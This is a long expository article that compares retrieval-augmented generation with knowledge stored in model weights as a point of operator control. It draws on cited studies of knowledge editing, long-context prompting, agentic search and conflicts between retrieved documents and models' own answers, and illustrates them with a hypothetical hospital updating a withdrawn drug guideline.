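# Retrieval-augmented generation versus parametric knowledge as a safety control point

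## Knowledge in the weights, knowledge in a store, and what a control point is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing which token is likely to come next. The content of an answer can come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, or from text that enters the model's input along with the question. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. The text in the input usually comes from a store, a collection of documents or facts kept outside the weights. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means selecting items from a store and placing them in the input before the model answers.

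Engineers adopted RAG mainly to make answers more accurate and current, but it is also useful for safety. The organisation that runs the system (the operator) can read, vet or delete a document in a store, or keep it from certain users. Doing the same to a fact in the weights is much harder, partly because of how training works.

### How facts sit in the weights

During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. No step assigns a fact to a specific location in the weights. A sentence about a drug's dose changes many weights by tiny amounts, and the next sentence, on another subject, changes many of the same weights again.

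Researchers have still tried to locate individual facts in the weights, and *Memory³* (2024) summarizes the early findings. The MLP block in each layer of a language model behaves somewhat like a table of keys and values. Each neuron in the block pairs a set of weights that responds to a pattern in the text with a set that raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. In BERT, an early language model, one group traced facts to one or a few "knowledge neurons" and updated single facts by manipulating those neurons. If that held in general, deleting a fact would be easy.

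The knowledge neuron thesis has not held up well. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls it "at best, an oversimplification", partly because the same editing methods also change how a model handles certain linguistic phenomena. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models often hold more facts than they have neurons, so one neuron must serve several facts, and a single fact may be spread across many neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) found different neurons that store the same fact, so switching one off may leave another to supply it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the search for knowledge neurons on 20 prompts and switched off the top 20 neurons for each. Surprisingly, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8 percentage points. Many of the same neurons turned up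 for nearly every prompt, which would be strange if each held a particular fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, directly tested whether finding a fact in a model helps to change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they garbled the subject's name in the input, then restored the model's internal state a few layers at a time to see where the right answer came back. They then overwrote each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that alters a whole matrix of weights in one layer. A fact's location barely helped to predict where the edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location raised that to 94.8%. Facts in the weights can therefore be edited, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the old fact is gone,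 since the edit may act somewhere else in the model.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report counter-evidence in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched for neurons tied to a particular person or place and, in Qwen2.5-7B, found a usable one for 131 of 200 popular entities. Reversing the signal of the "Obama" neuron cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump barely changed. A single neuron is a far more compact point of control than the earlier work would suggest. But reversing the neuron's signal blocks recall of everything about Obama, when an operator might want to remove only one statement, and the effect was weaker in the other models they tried.

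*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that a few individual weights are critical to the general performance of the OLMo models, while zeroing the largest weights in Gemma-2-9B-it does no harm. But none of this research isolates a weight whose deletion removes one fact and leaves the others intact.

### RAG from store to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They called the weights "parametric memory" and the searchable documents "non-parametric memory".

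The store was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Before any question arrived, a small network built an index by turning every piece into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that a question and the passages that answer it lie close together. A second network turned each question into a vector of the same kind, which served as the query. The retriever, the component that selects items from the store, picked the pieces whose vectors best matched the query, 5 or 10 of them during training. The system then joined each selected piece to the question, and a model called BART, with 400 million weights, wrote the answer from these inputs.

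In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the selected pieces z. The first factor is the retriever's score for a piece. The second is the probability that BART writes that answer with the piece in front of it. A document outside the store adds nothing to the sum. BART's weights, though, enter every term through the second factor, so taking a document out of the store cannot by itself rule an answer out. On questions from the Natural Questions set where no retrieved piece contained the right answer, the system still got 11.8% right.

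Current systems follow the same order but use different components. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that systems usually put the question and the selected passages into the prompt of a model whose weights stay fixed. Many also combine vector matching with keyword search and re-rank the results before adding them to the prompt.

The most interesting experiment for safety in the 2020 paper is a small one. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, once with an index of the 2016 Wikipedia and once with the 2018 one, without changing any weights between the two runs. With the matching index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4%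 of the 2018 leaders. The 2018 Wikipedia still mentions many former leaders, which may be why the 12% figure is the higher of the two.

Long-context prompting drops the retriever's selection step. A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. With windows now past a million tokens, an operator can put whole documents, or a whole small collection, in the input without a retriever or a query, though someone still decides which documents to include.

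Agentic search, by contrast, makes selection more elaborate. The model chooses what to look for, reads the results and searches again until it stops. Tang and colleagues call a system agentic only if the model picks its next search based on what it has just read, which excludes a pipeline that loops three times because its designer set it to. In the systems they examined, the agent never controls what the index contains. They regard this as a shortcoming because the index and search policy are not optimised together. They propose putting indexing under the agent's control, though an operator who relies on the index for safety would have reason to object.

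### A withdrawn guideline

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an assistant for its doctors on a model rented from a vendor. For years, a national guideline has set the dose of a drug at 10 mg per kilogram. On Monday, the issuing body withdraws the guideline because that dose has harmed patients, and publishes a new one with a dose of 5 mg per kilogram. On Tuesday, a doctor asks the assistant for the dose.

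If the answer comes from the weights, it is probably 10 mg, because the vendor trained the model before Monday, on the old guideline and the many pages that repeated it. The answer comes with no source, and the hospital has no access to the weights.

With RAG, a pharmacist deletes the old guideline from the hospital's store on Monday and adds the new one. On Tuesday the retriever selects the new passage, the model writes 5 mg, and the doctor can read the passage.

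The third possibility is to put every guideline the hospital uses in the prompt. If the pharmacist has removed the old file from the folder, the answer is again 5 mg. If someone added the new file without removing the old one, the input contains both doses and the answer is hard to predict. In either case, the hospital cannot tell from the input alone which document the answer was based on, because the input contains all of them.

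### Four tests for a control point

A control point is a place where an operator can change what a system knows or may draw on, with an effect on its answers that someone can check. A proposed control point has to pass four tests:

1. The operator can reach it.
2. A change there alters the answers.
3. No bypass defeats it. A bypass is an answer that reaches the user by a route the control does not cover, such as the weights, the open web or a document the user supplies.
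4. Someone can check the result.

The hospital's store passes the first test easily, and the weights fail it, at least for a hospital that rents its model.

The second is less certain than it looks. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a retriever as part of a system's memory only when what it returns reproducibly affects the output, and the world-leaders experiment shows that it can. But a model may also override the retrieved passage. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models are less likely to adopt a supplied value when it is further from their own answer, and when their confidence in that answer is higher. This is a problem for the hospital, because large corrections to a dose matter most. However, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmarks in which models relied heavily on retrieved text whether it was right or wrong. If that is typical,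 the store gives strong control over the output, but its errors also reach the user. Results differ enough between models and subjects that the hospital would have to test its own system.

The store's main weakness is that it can be bypassed. A doctor can paste in an old PDF, or an assistant with web access can find a copy of the withdrawn guideline on a clinic's site. Efforts to save money can also create a less obvious bypass. Wang and colleagues recommend retrieving only when the model's confidence is low, and cite earlier work that cut retrieval calls by about 40% on one question set without losing accuracy. But the model would have high confidence in the withdrawn dose, which appeared many times in its training data. A system built this way could therefore skip the store on the very question for which the pharmacist updated it.

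As Tang and colleagues point out, a citation may only supply a source for an answer the model already had. To credit the store, one has to show that the model could not answer correctly without the evidence and that the evidence changed the answer. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tests this by removing, replacing or duplicating single pieces of evidence and measuring the effect. *FIDES* (2026) keeps the retrieved passage and rewrites only the words that carry the answer, for 8,000 questions from each of two standard sets, to see whether the output follows the text or reverts to the weights. The hospital could run a similar test by putting an invented dose into a test copy of its store and asking the question.

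### The argument under examination

The worry about losing this control has three premises.

1. Longer context windows or larger models will make retrieval unnecessary.
2. Retrieval is where operators exercise provenance (the record of which source an answer came from), curation, fast removal and withholding, which means keeping knowledge out of the weights and supplying it from a store only to those allowed to have it.
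3. Nothing inside the model can do the same work.

The conclusion is that when retrieval goes, the control goes with it.

People in the field hold something like the first premise. Wang and colleagues write that RAG's advantages have become "less pronounced and necessary" as models improve, though they list uses that still need it, including private data and real-time information. Some researchers are also trying to eliminate the lookup. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains a network to reproduce what retrieval would have contributed, so it can answer without an index or search. Its gain over the base model is small, from 32.83 to 34.48 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, but deleting something from the store later would not remove what the network had already absorbed. Other work moves in the opposite direction. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues,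 2026) describes builders of AI agents moving capability out of the weights and into external structures that people can inspect.

The designers' intentions support the second premise. Lewis and colleagues valued their index partly because people can read and edit it, and *Memory in Large Language Models* treats the ability to update and audit external memory as the reason for having it. Whether operators get those benefits in practice is a separate question. The third premise is the most open to challenge. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, challenges it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) also challenges it, by moving hazardous knowledge into parts of the network that a developer can remove.

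Even if all three premises were true, much would depend on what "retrieval" means. Longer windows would eliminate the retriever but leave a folder of documents that the operator fills and empties. Larger models would eliminate the folder too, if they really made documents unnecessary. The pharmacist can still remove the old guideline on Monday afternoon if only the retriever is gone, but without the folder she has to wait for the vendor.

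## Whether long context windows replace retrieval

Putting the hospital's whole folder of guidelines in the prompt removes the retriever, but the pharmacist can still edit the folder. The system still needs a store to hold the documents, selection of the parts relevant to a question, and reading, in which the model interprets those parts. With a long context window, the model can do the selection itself as it writes, but the documents remain outside its weights.

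Whether a long window makes the retriever unnecessary depends a great deal on how big the collection is.

### What fits in a window, and at what price

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the context window of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as up to 1.05 million tokens, which is enough for several long manuals. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wikipedia index of about 3 billion tokens, which would fill nearly 2,900 such windows. If windows grew tenfold, the index would still fill almost 290 of them, so a system would have to select which part to load.

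Filling a long context window also costs more than retrieving a few passages. Hamilton and colleagues list GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model with a window of 400,000 tokens, at $0.75 per million input tokens, so filling its window once costs 30 cents. The passages in the Wikipedia index average 140 tokens, so five of them come to 700 tokens and cost about a twentieth of a cent. At any flat price per token, filling GPT-5.5's larger window costs 1,500 times as much as five passages. Processing the entire index with GPT-5.4 mini to answer one question would cost about $2,250.

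List prices are only a rough guide to the price gap between long prompts and retrieval. Some vendors charge a higher rate for very long prompts, which widens the gap. Many also discount input that repeats from one request to the next, which narrows it. An operator who puts the same manuals at the start of every prompt is likely to get that discount. With a 90% discount, the Wikipedia question would still cost $225, but for a few manuals and a steady stream of questions, the discount could remove most of retrieval's price advantage.

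### A model that selects for itself

Kinderman and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Technion, treat long-context prompting and retrieval as the same operation at different scales, since both require finding a small amount of evidence in a large body of text. In their system, UNREAL, the model that writes the answer also searches for the evidence.

Before any question arrives, the model reads each passage on its own. The system saves the model's internal state at one layer and compresses it into seven vectors per passage, which form the index. When a question comes in, an ordinary keyword search finds five likely passages. The system feeds the model those passages, the question and 64 "retrieval tokens", which are trained vectors with no text of their own. Because they come last, the model's internal state at these tokens reflects everything before them. The system blends those states across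 layers and averages them into four query vectors. A passage's score is then

score = Σₐ max_b (qₐ · k_b)

where qₐ is one of the four query vectors and k_b one of the passage's seven. In words, the system finds the best match in the passage for each query vector and adds up the four results. The text of the top-scoring passages goes into a fresh prompt, and the same model answers from it. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts fewer than 500,000 added numbers, so that passages with the evidence score higher than similar passages without it.

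This removes the separate retriever and keeps nearly everything an operator would want from it. The pharmacist could delete a passage along with its seven vectors, and the hospital could log which passages went into the final prompt. But the index consists of one model's internal states, so a hospital that switched models would have to encode its whole store again.

Kinderman and colleagues searched the full Wikipedia index and counted a search as successful only if the top ten passages included all the annotated evidence. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, the best version of UNREAL succeeded 73.2% of the time, against 49.1% for the strongest conventional system. On the harder MuSiQue set it succeeded 14.4% of the time, against 8.8%, so selecting the right passages is still a serious weak point even in a system designed to improve it.

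They also compared selection with long-context prompting. They hid the evidence for each of 2,000 questions among random Wikipedia passages and increased the total text from 8,000 tokens to 100 million. The method follows LOFT, a 2024 benchmark for testing whether long-context models can replace retrieval. When the model had to read everything, its accuracy dropped sharply as the text grew, until the computation became infeasible. Systems that selected evidence first did much better, and UNREAL could still draw evidence from 100 million tokens, about 95 times GPT-5.5's context window. Real collections are probably harder than this test, because random passages are easy to ignore. In a separate experiment, Kinderman and colleagues found that passages resembling the evidence confused the model more than random ones did.

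Results on existing benchmarks were less one-sided. NoLiMa hides a fact in a long text and asks about it in different words. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking which character cannot eat brandade when the text says only that Stuart is vegan. The model has to know that brandade contains fish. At 128,000 tokens, a model reading the full text got 1.0% of such questions right, and UNREAL raised that to 24.83%. That is a large improvement, but a system that gets three in four questions wrong is still too unreliable for a hospital. On LV-Eval, with texts of 256,000 words, UNREAL raised a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 49.97% to 54.66%. UNREAL also scored highest on the retrieval tasks in HELMET, at 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but Kinderman and colleagues describe full context as a strong baseline there.

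These results have two limitations. The models are small, with roughly 4 to 35 billion weights, and the large commercial models may handle long inputs better. The tasks also all have sparse evidence, meaning a few passages are enough to answer the question. Kinderman and colleagues acknowledge that other problems require combining information from a large part of the text. For example, five passages would not be enough to tell a doctor which of the hospital's guidelines contradict each other on dosing in children.

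### When the whole collection fits

Long-context prompting looks best when the document collection is small. Hamilton and colleagues tested it on safety training for factory workers, using the manuals for a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot. They asked GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano 162 questions. Each model answered every question three times, once with passages from a keyword search, once with passages from a semantic search (which matches meaning rather than words), and once with all three manuals in the prompt. GPT-5 Pro then compared the 972 answers with expert-approved ones.

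With all the manuals in the prompt, the models answered 73.1% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% with semantic search. Only the long-context answer was correct in 52 cases, and only the semantic-search answer in 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0049). Keyword search did worse than either, at 62.35% for the mini model and 59.26% for the nano model. Response times did not differ significantly.

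Answering a question with long context used 247,754 input tokens on average and cost 11.8 cents, 26 times the 0.45 cents for semantic search. Those figures match the full list price, so they include no discount for repeated input. If the repeated manuals were discounted by 90%, the ratio would fall below three. Even at full price, an extra 11 cents per question seems reasonable for nearly eight more correct answers per hundred on topics such as a robot's emergency stop, although a small manufacturer with thousands of questions might disagree.

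The accuracy figures have one flaw that matters for safety. GPT-5 Pro marked some answers wrong even though they correctly stated that the manuals did not contain the information, because the approved answer relied on outside knowledge. This affected all three methods and penalized a kind of refusal that an operator would usually want.

Retrieval can lose even with the same manuals to search because, as Banerjee and colleagues found, a retriever is much better at finding one relevant passage than at finding all the passages a question needs. Cutting documents into passages also removes context such as the title, author and date. This could be dangerous with the withdrawn guideline. If the notice of withdrawal is on the cover page and the dose is on page 14, a retriever may return only page 14, while a model with the whole document in its input at least has both pages.

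Their comparison is uneven, though, as they point out. For one of their benchmarks, a collection of 609 news articles, the long-context models received every article that contained the evidence plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609. The researchers had therefore already done most of the selection for the long-context models. An operator with a large store would need a retriever to do the same.

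Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, make a stronger case for long context by training models to read better. Their models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, alternate between reasoning and quoting passages from the document in the prompt. During training, each quoted passage s earns a reward of

r = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s)

Here L(s) measures how hard the passage s is for a separate, fixed model to predict with no other information, and L(s | x, c) measures how hard it is to predict given the question x and the document c. The score is close to 0 for a passage that anyone could have guessed and close to 1 for a specific figure or name that only the document could supply.

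Yu and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. Using long-context reasoning, it scored 36.23%, higher than every retrieval baseline they tried. A standard retrieval system using a public model of the same size scored 34.59%, and the best of three agentic search systems, all with 7 billion parameters, scored 28.43%.

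LongR beat the standard retrieval system only narrowly, however, and its own score ranged from 35.79% to 37.77% across random seeds. Yu and colleagues had trained their model to reason over long documents, while the standard system used an off-the-shelf model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On documents longer than 128,000 tokens, the most relevant case, retrieval was slightly ahead, at 39.81% to 39.12%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so none of these systems did well. The experiment shows that training can improve long-context reading a lot (the same model scored 26.64% before this stage of training), which is a reason to expect the accuracy argument for retrieval to weaken.

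There is also evidence that input length itself hurts model performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems that models could solve. When the input totaled 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

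Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank space, so distraction doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. They then blocked the model from attending to the filler, leaving only the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama-3's score for adding up three variables fell from 97% to 47%. Finding the right text and using it therefore appear to be separate problems.

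Those are old, small models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, commercial models of the time, mostly lost far less, and both still added the variables perfectly after 30,000 tokens of blank space. Hamilton and colleagues got their best results on newer models with inputs eight times as long. Having all the evidence helped those models more than the length hurt them. An operator who cares about accuracy therefore has good reason to try dropping the retriever when the collection fits comfortably in the window.

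Du and colleagues' remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant facts, then answer from a new, short prompt containing only those facts and the question. On school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral-7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method is a form of retrieval in which the model is the retriever and the original prompt is the store.

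### Letting the model search the store

An operator can also use both methods. In *Route Before Retrieve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model choose between retrieval and long context for each question, based on the question, a short opening excerpt from the document, and basic details such as its title, type and length. Reading a 100,000-token document in full costs them about 2.8 cents, while the routing decision costs about a tenth of a cent, or less with a small router. On a single attempt, the router picked the better method about 70% of the time with written guidelines and 53% without them.

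This kind of routing is safer than retrieving only when the model's confidence is low, because both routes give the model the operator's documents. But the pharmacist needs to make sure the old guideline is deleted from both the retriever's index and the original files, or the long-context route will still give it to the model.

In agentic search, the model does more of the work. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak et al., 2026) describes a system that Microsoft built for searching company documents. The model has four tools. The first searches the whole store and returns short extracts, each with a reference number. The second searches for words within one document, and the third opens a document, 1,800 lines at a time. The fourth summarises the work so far when the conversation approaches 128,000 tokens, after which the system discards retrieved text that the model has not marked for keeping. The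 model can use up to 15 rounds of tool calls before it has to answer.

The researchers tested the system on FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about 84 company filings totaling 9.8 million tokens, more than nine times GPT-5.5's context window. With GPT-5-mini, the system answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.24% for traditional RAG. The same model got 94% when given the correct pages directly, so having to search for them lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. The system used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search but only about 1% of the filings' total.

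A second test suggests that the gain came from the searching itself. BRIGHT is a set of difficult questions from online forums, scored by the share of a question's relevant documents that the top-ranked result captures. The company search engine averaged 8.41% when it ran once and 49.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 directed it. The best alternative retriever scored 27.8%. Suresh and colleagues found the system weakest on questions with many relevant documents. On the part of BRIGHT that averages nearly seven per question, even the better model scored only 7.1%. This is partly due to the measure. When a question has seven relevant documents, a correct top result scores only about 14%, so an average of 7.1% means a correct document came first roughly half the time.

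These results are encouraging for control. The model took over nearly all of the document selection, and accuracy went up, yet every document it read came from a store that the company runs. The operator can also log each search and each opened document, since each is a separate step. The log has to be kept outside the conversation, because the system deletes old results from the conversation to save space.

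The hospital would still want to change some of the instructions. Suresh and colleagues tell the model to search before answering "when uncertain". They also tell it to search first for any work-related question, which should catch most of the risky cases, but a model that is confident in the 10 mg dose may still answer without searching. They also tell it to reuse earlier results instead of searching again. That saves tokens, but a doctor who began a conversation before the pharmacist deleted the guideline could keep getting the old dose until the conversation ends. Long-context prompting has the same problem, because a deletion only affects prompts that the system builds afterwards.

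### What long-context prompting weakens

Long-context prompting leaves the store in place, but the operator loses, among other things, the record of which passages the system selected. If a retriever supplies five short passages and the answer is wrong, the pharmacist can read all five in a few minutes and check whether one contains the error. In the factory experiment, the equivalent record would be three entire manuals, the same three for every question.

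That record is still useful. If the hospital kept a copy of the prompt and the old guideline was not in it, the 10 mg dose must have come from somewhere else, most likely the weights. But the operator can no longer narrow an answer down to a passage without the model's help. A model can quote the text it consults, as LongR does, but those quotations are part of its output and someone has to check them, whereas a retriever's log doesn't depend on what the model writes.

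Filtering by user also becomes harder. A retriever can check permissions during the search and return only what the user may read. Suresh and colleagues state that their system preserves the access controls on company documents, although they report no test of it. With long-context prompting, the model receives everything in the prompt, so the operator has to do all the filtering before building it.

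Suppose the hospital's folder includes the protocol for an unpublished drug trial, which only the trial staff may see. If the hospital uses the same prompt for everyone, the protocol is in the input even when a visiting student asks a question, and the only protection is an instruction not to reveal it. To avoid that, the hospital needs a separate version of the folder for each level of access, and must update all of them when the pharmacist withdraws a guideline. It may also lose part of the discount for repeated input, since different users' prompts would no longer begin with the same text.

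## Whether larger models replace retrieval

A larger model could replace the pharmacist's folder only if it reliably recalled the facts in the folder and those facts stayed true after training ended.

### How much the weights can hold

Models learn a fact much better when it appears on thousands of pages than when it appears on one. Mallen and colleagues studied this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) using PopQA, a set of questions they generated from Wikidata, a public database. They gave each question a popularity score as a proxy for how often its subject is discussed online. The models of the time did much better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Because popularity can be estimated from the question alone, the researchers could use it to decide when to retrieve. This rule has the same weakness as skipping retrieval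 whenever the model is confident.

There is also a limit on how much fits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. The Wikipedia index that Kinderman and colleagues searched has about 3 billion tokens, and recording one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes at most 16 bits. Storing the whole index word for word would therefore take

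3 billion tokens × 16 bits = 48 billion bits

48 billion bits ÷ 2 bits per weight = 24 billion weights

The true requirement is lower, because text is partly predictable and a model needs only the facts, not the wording. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, a 2025 model from his company xAI, has 3 trillion weights, according to the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025). That is 125 times the estimate for Wikipedia, and the hospital's guidelines would take up a tiny fraction of that capacity. But Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, retrieved from a much larger collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, which would need 11.2 trillion weights by the same crude count.

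The two-bit figure comes from favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on invented biographies, written in clean sentences, with each fact repeated many times. When they repeated the facts less often, the models stored less per weight. Real training data mentions many facts once or twice, sometimes in contradictory versions, and the same weights also have to handle grammar, code and reasoning. Two bits per weight is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a model would store in practice. Even so, a large model probably has room for most of what a typical operator keeps in a retrieval store, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason operators keep using retrieval.

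### What current models recall

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, measured how much models actually recall. They used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models had no documents or search tools, and the prompt told them that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. Another model then marked each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two of the resulting measures are

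accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that always declines scores 0%, and one that always guesses scores close to 100%.

In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions, even though it was told to abstain when unsure.

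Recall has improved quickly since then. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the highest accuracy on the same version of the test was 57%, by GPT-5.5. By September, its *AA-Omniscience* page listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for 2025 models, not for later ones. But a gain of 28 percentage points in under a year is too large to dismiss, and anyone who argued in 2025 that models can't recall specialist facts would need to revise that claim.

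A model can recall more than another and still give more wrong answers. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from its benchmark, which left 3,000. On the resulting *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 again has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it failed to get right, a share known as the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. A hospital that had to work without a retrieval store would be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it recalls less.

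Among models with public weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with the number of weights, but larger models do not consistently hallucinate less. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest hallucination rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. A model can achieve that rate by declining nearly every question, so the figure is not evidence of knowledge, but it does show that a model doesn't need to be large to abstain.

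Newer models are also getting better at retrieval. Google DeepMind (2025) compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its FACTS benchmarks. The error rate fell by 35% on questions answered from memory and by 55% on questions answered with a search tool. This is only one pair of models, tested by their developer, but it is a reason to doubt that better recall will steadily close the gap with retrieval.

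### Facts that size cannot absorb

The AA-Omniscience questions suit a large model because they concern published facts that rarely change. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on something that first became public in 2025. Much of the information a hospital needs is unpublished or changes often.

Making a model larger does not give it information that was missing from its training data. If a manufacturer recalls a batch of a drug on Thursday, the weights of a model trained in the spring will not contain the recall. Private information, such as a patient's potassium level this morning, is also missing. The vendor never had that record, and putting it into weights that serve other customers would be a bad idea even if it were possible.

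Facts that change cause more trouble, because the model has already learned the old answer, as it has with the withdrawn dose. Even a model retrained every month would be up to a month behind the pharmacist, and for years the old dose would still appear on far more pages than the new one.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) could in principle move the store's content into the weights. Tu (2026) tried something similar in *Externalise the Memory* with a robot arm that has to reach a cube. A model with a store of notes and images from its own past attempts produced the training examples. Models trained on examples that included the notes did only 1 percentage point better than models trained on the movements alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Attaching the store while the robot worked added 23 points in the comparison that Tu had registered in advance,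 and 34 points in an exploratory comparison where the weights were identical.

Tu's explanation is that training taught the model the average correction, while the store supplied the correction for the situation at hand. This explanation fits patient records better than guidelines. The result also comes from a single motor-skill task and one training method, and on a second, harder task the store's advantage shrank to 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Still, including the information in the training examples clearly did not guarantee that the model would learn to use it.

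### When the document and the weights disagree

An operator who keeps the document store still has to deal with what the model learned in training. A larger model will already have learned more of the facts in the store, sometimes in an older version, so its knowledge will conflict with the documents more often.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou studied such conflicts. They tested six models from 2024 on 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses that were based on UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. They first recorded each model's answer without a document, then gave the model a document containing either the correct answer or an altered one. Altered doses ranged from a tenth to ten times the true value.

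| Model | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3 | 4.1% | 52.9% |

In the middle column, the models kept a wrong answer from their weights despite a correct document at most 7.4% of the time. The column covers only questions that the models had got wrong, and they were probably unsure of many of those answers. Models keep their answers more often when they are confident, so the rate for the withdrawn dose in the pharmacist's case is probably higher.

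One of their examples concerns the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, but the correct figure was 30 mg. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 mg or a false 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 12 mg or 300 mg. Rejecting 300 mg seems sensible, but rejecting 12 mg is more worrying for the hospital, because the pharmacist's cut from 10 mg per kilogram to 5 mg is proportionally larger than a cut from 20 mg to 12 mg. A single example proves little, but the same test would be easy to run on the hospital's own assistant.

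Yeh and Li tested the newer models Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They called a question easy for a model if the model could answer it without a document, and hard if it could not. They then supplied one document that was either relevant, similar in subject but unhelpful, or random.

When given a relevant document, Gemma3-27B correctly answered 90.4% of the easy questions in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 65.2% of the hard ones. It answered 27.8% of the hard questions wrongly and abstained on the rest. For that model and question set, 27.8% is best read as an upper limit on how often the weights prevail over the document. Yeh and Li did not plant contradictions, and some of the wrong answers may come from misreading or from documents that contained only part of the answer. They also found that a relevant document changed the models' internal states surprisingly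 little, and that the later layers increasingly emphasised parametric knowledge over the document.

The results for unhelpful documents are more favorable for control. Given a random document with an easy question, Gemma3-27B abstained 97.6% of the time and answered correctly only 1.7% of the time, even though the answer was in its parametric knowledge. The version without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, still answered 89.4% of those questions correctly. Yeh and Li regard this effect of tuning as a defect, since a useful assistant should fall back on its parametric knowledge. It might benefit the hospital, however. If the pharmacist had deleted the old guideline before the new one was ready, the assistant would be more likely to say it had no answer than to give the old dose from memory.

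When real retrievers miss, though, they usually return something close, such as the dose of a related drug, rather than random text. Given such documents, Gemma3-27B abstained on 61.8% of the easy questions and answered 29.7% wrongly, including questions it would have got right with no document. An empty result may therefore be safer than a poor one, and an operator can set the retriever to return nothing when no passage matches well.

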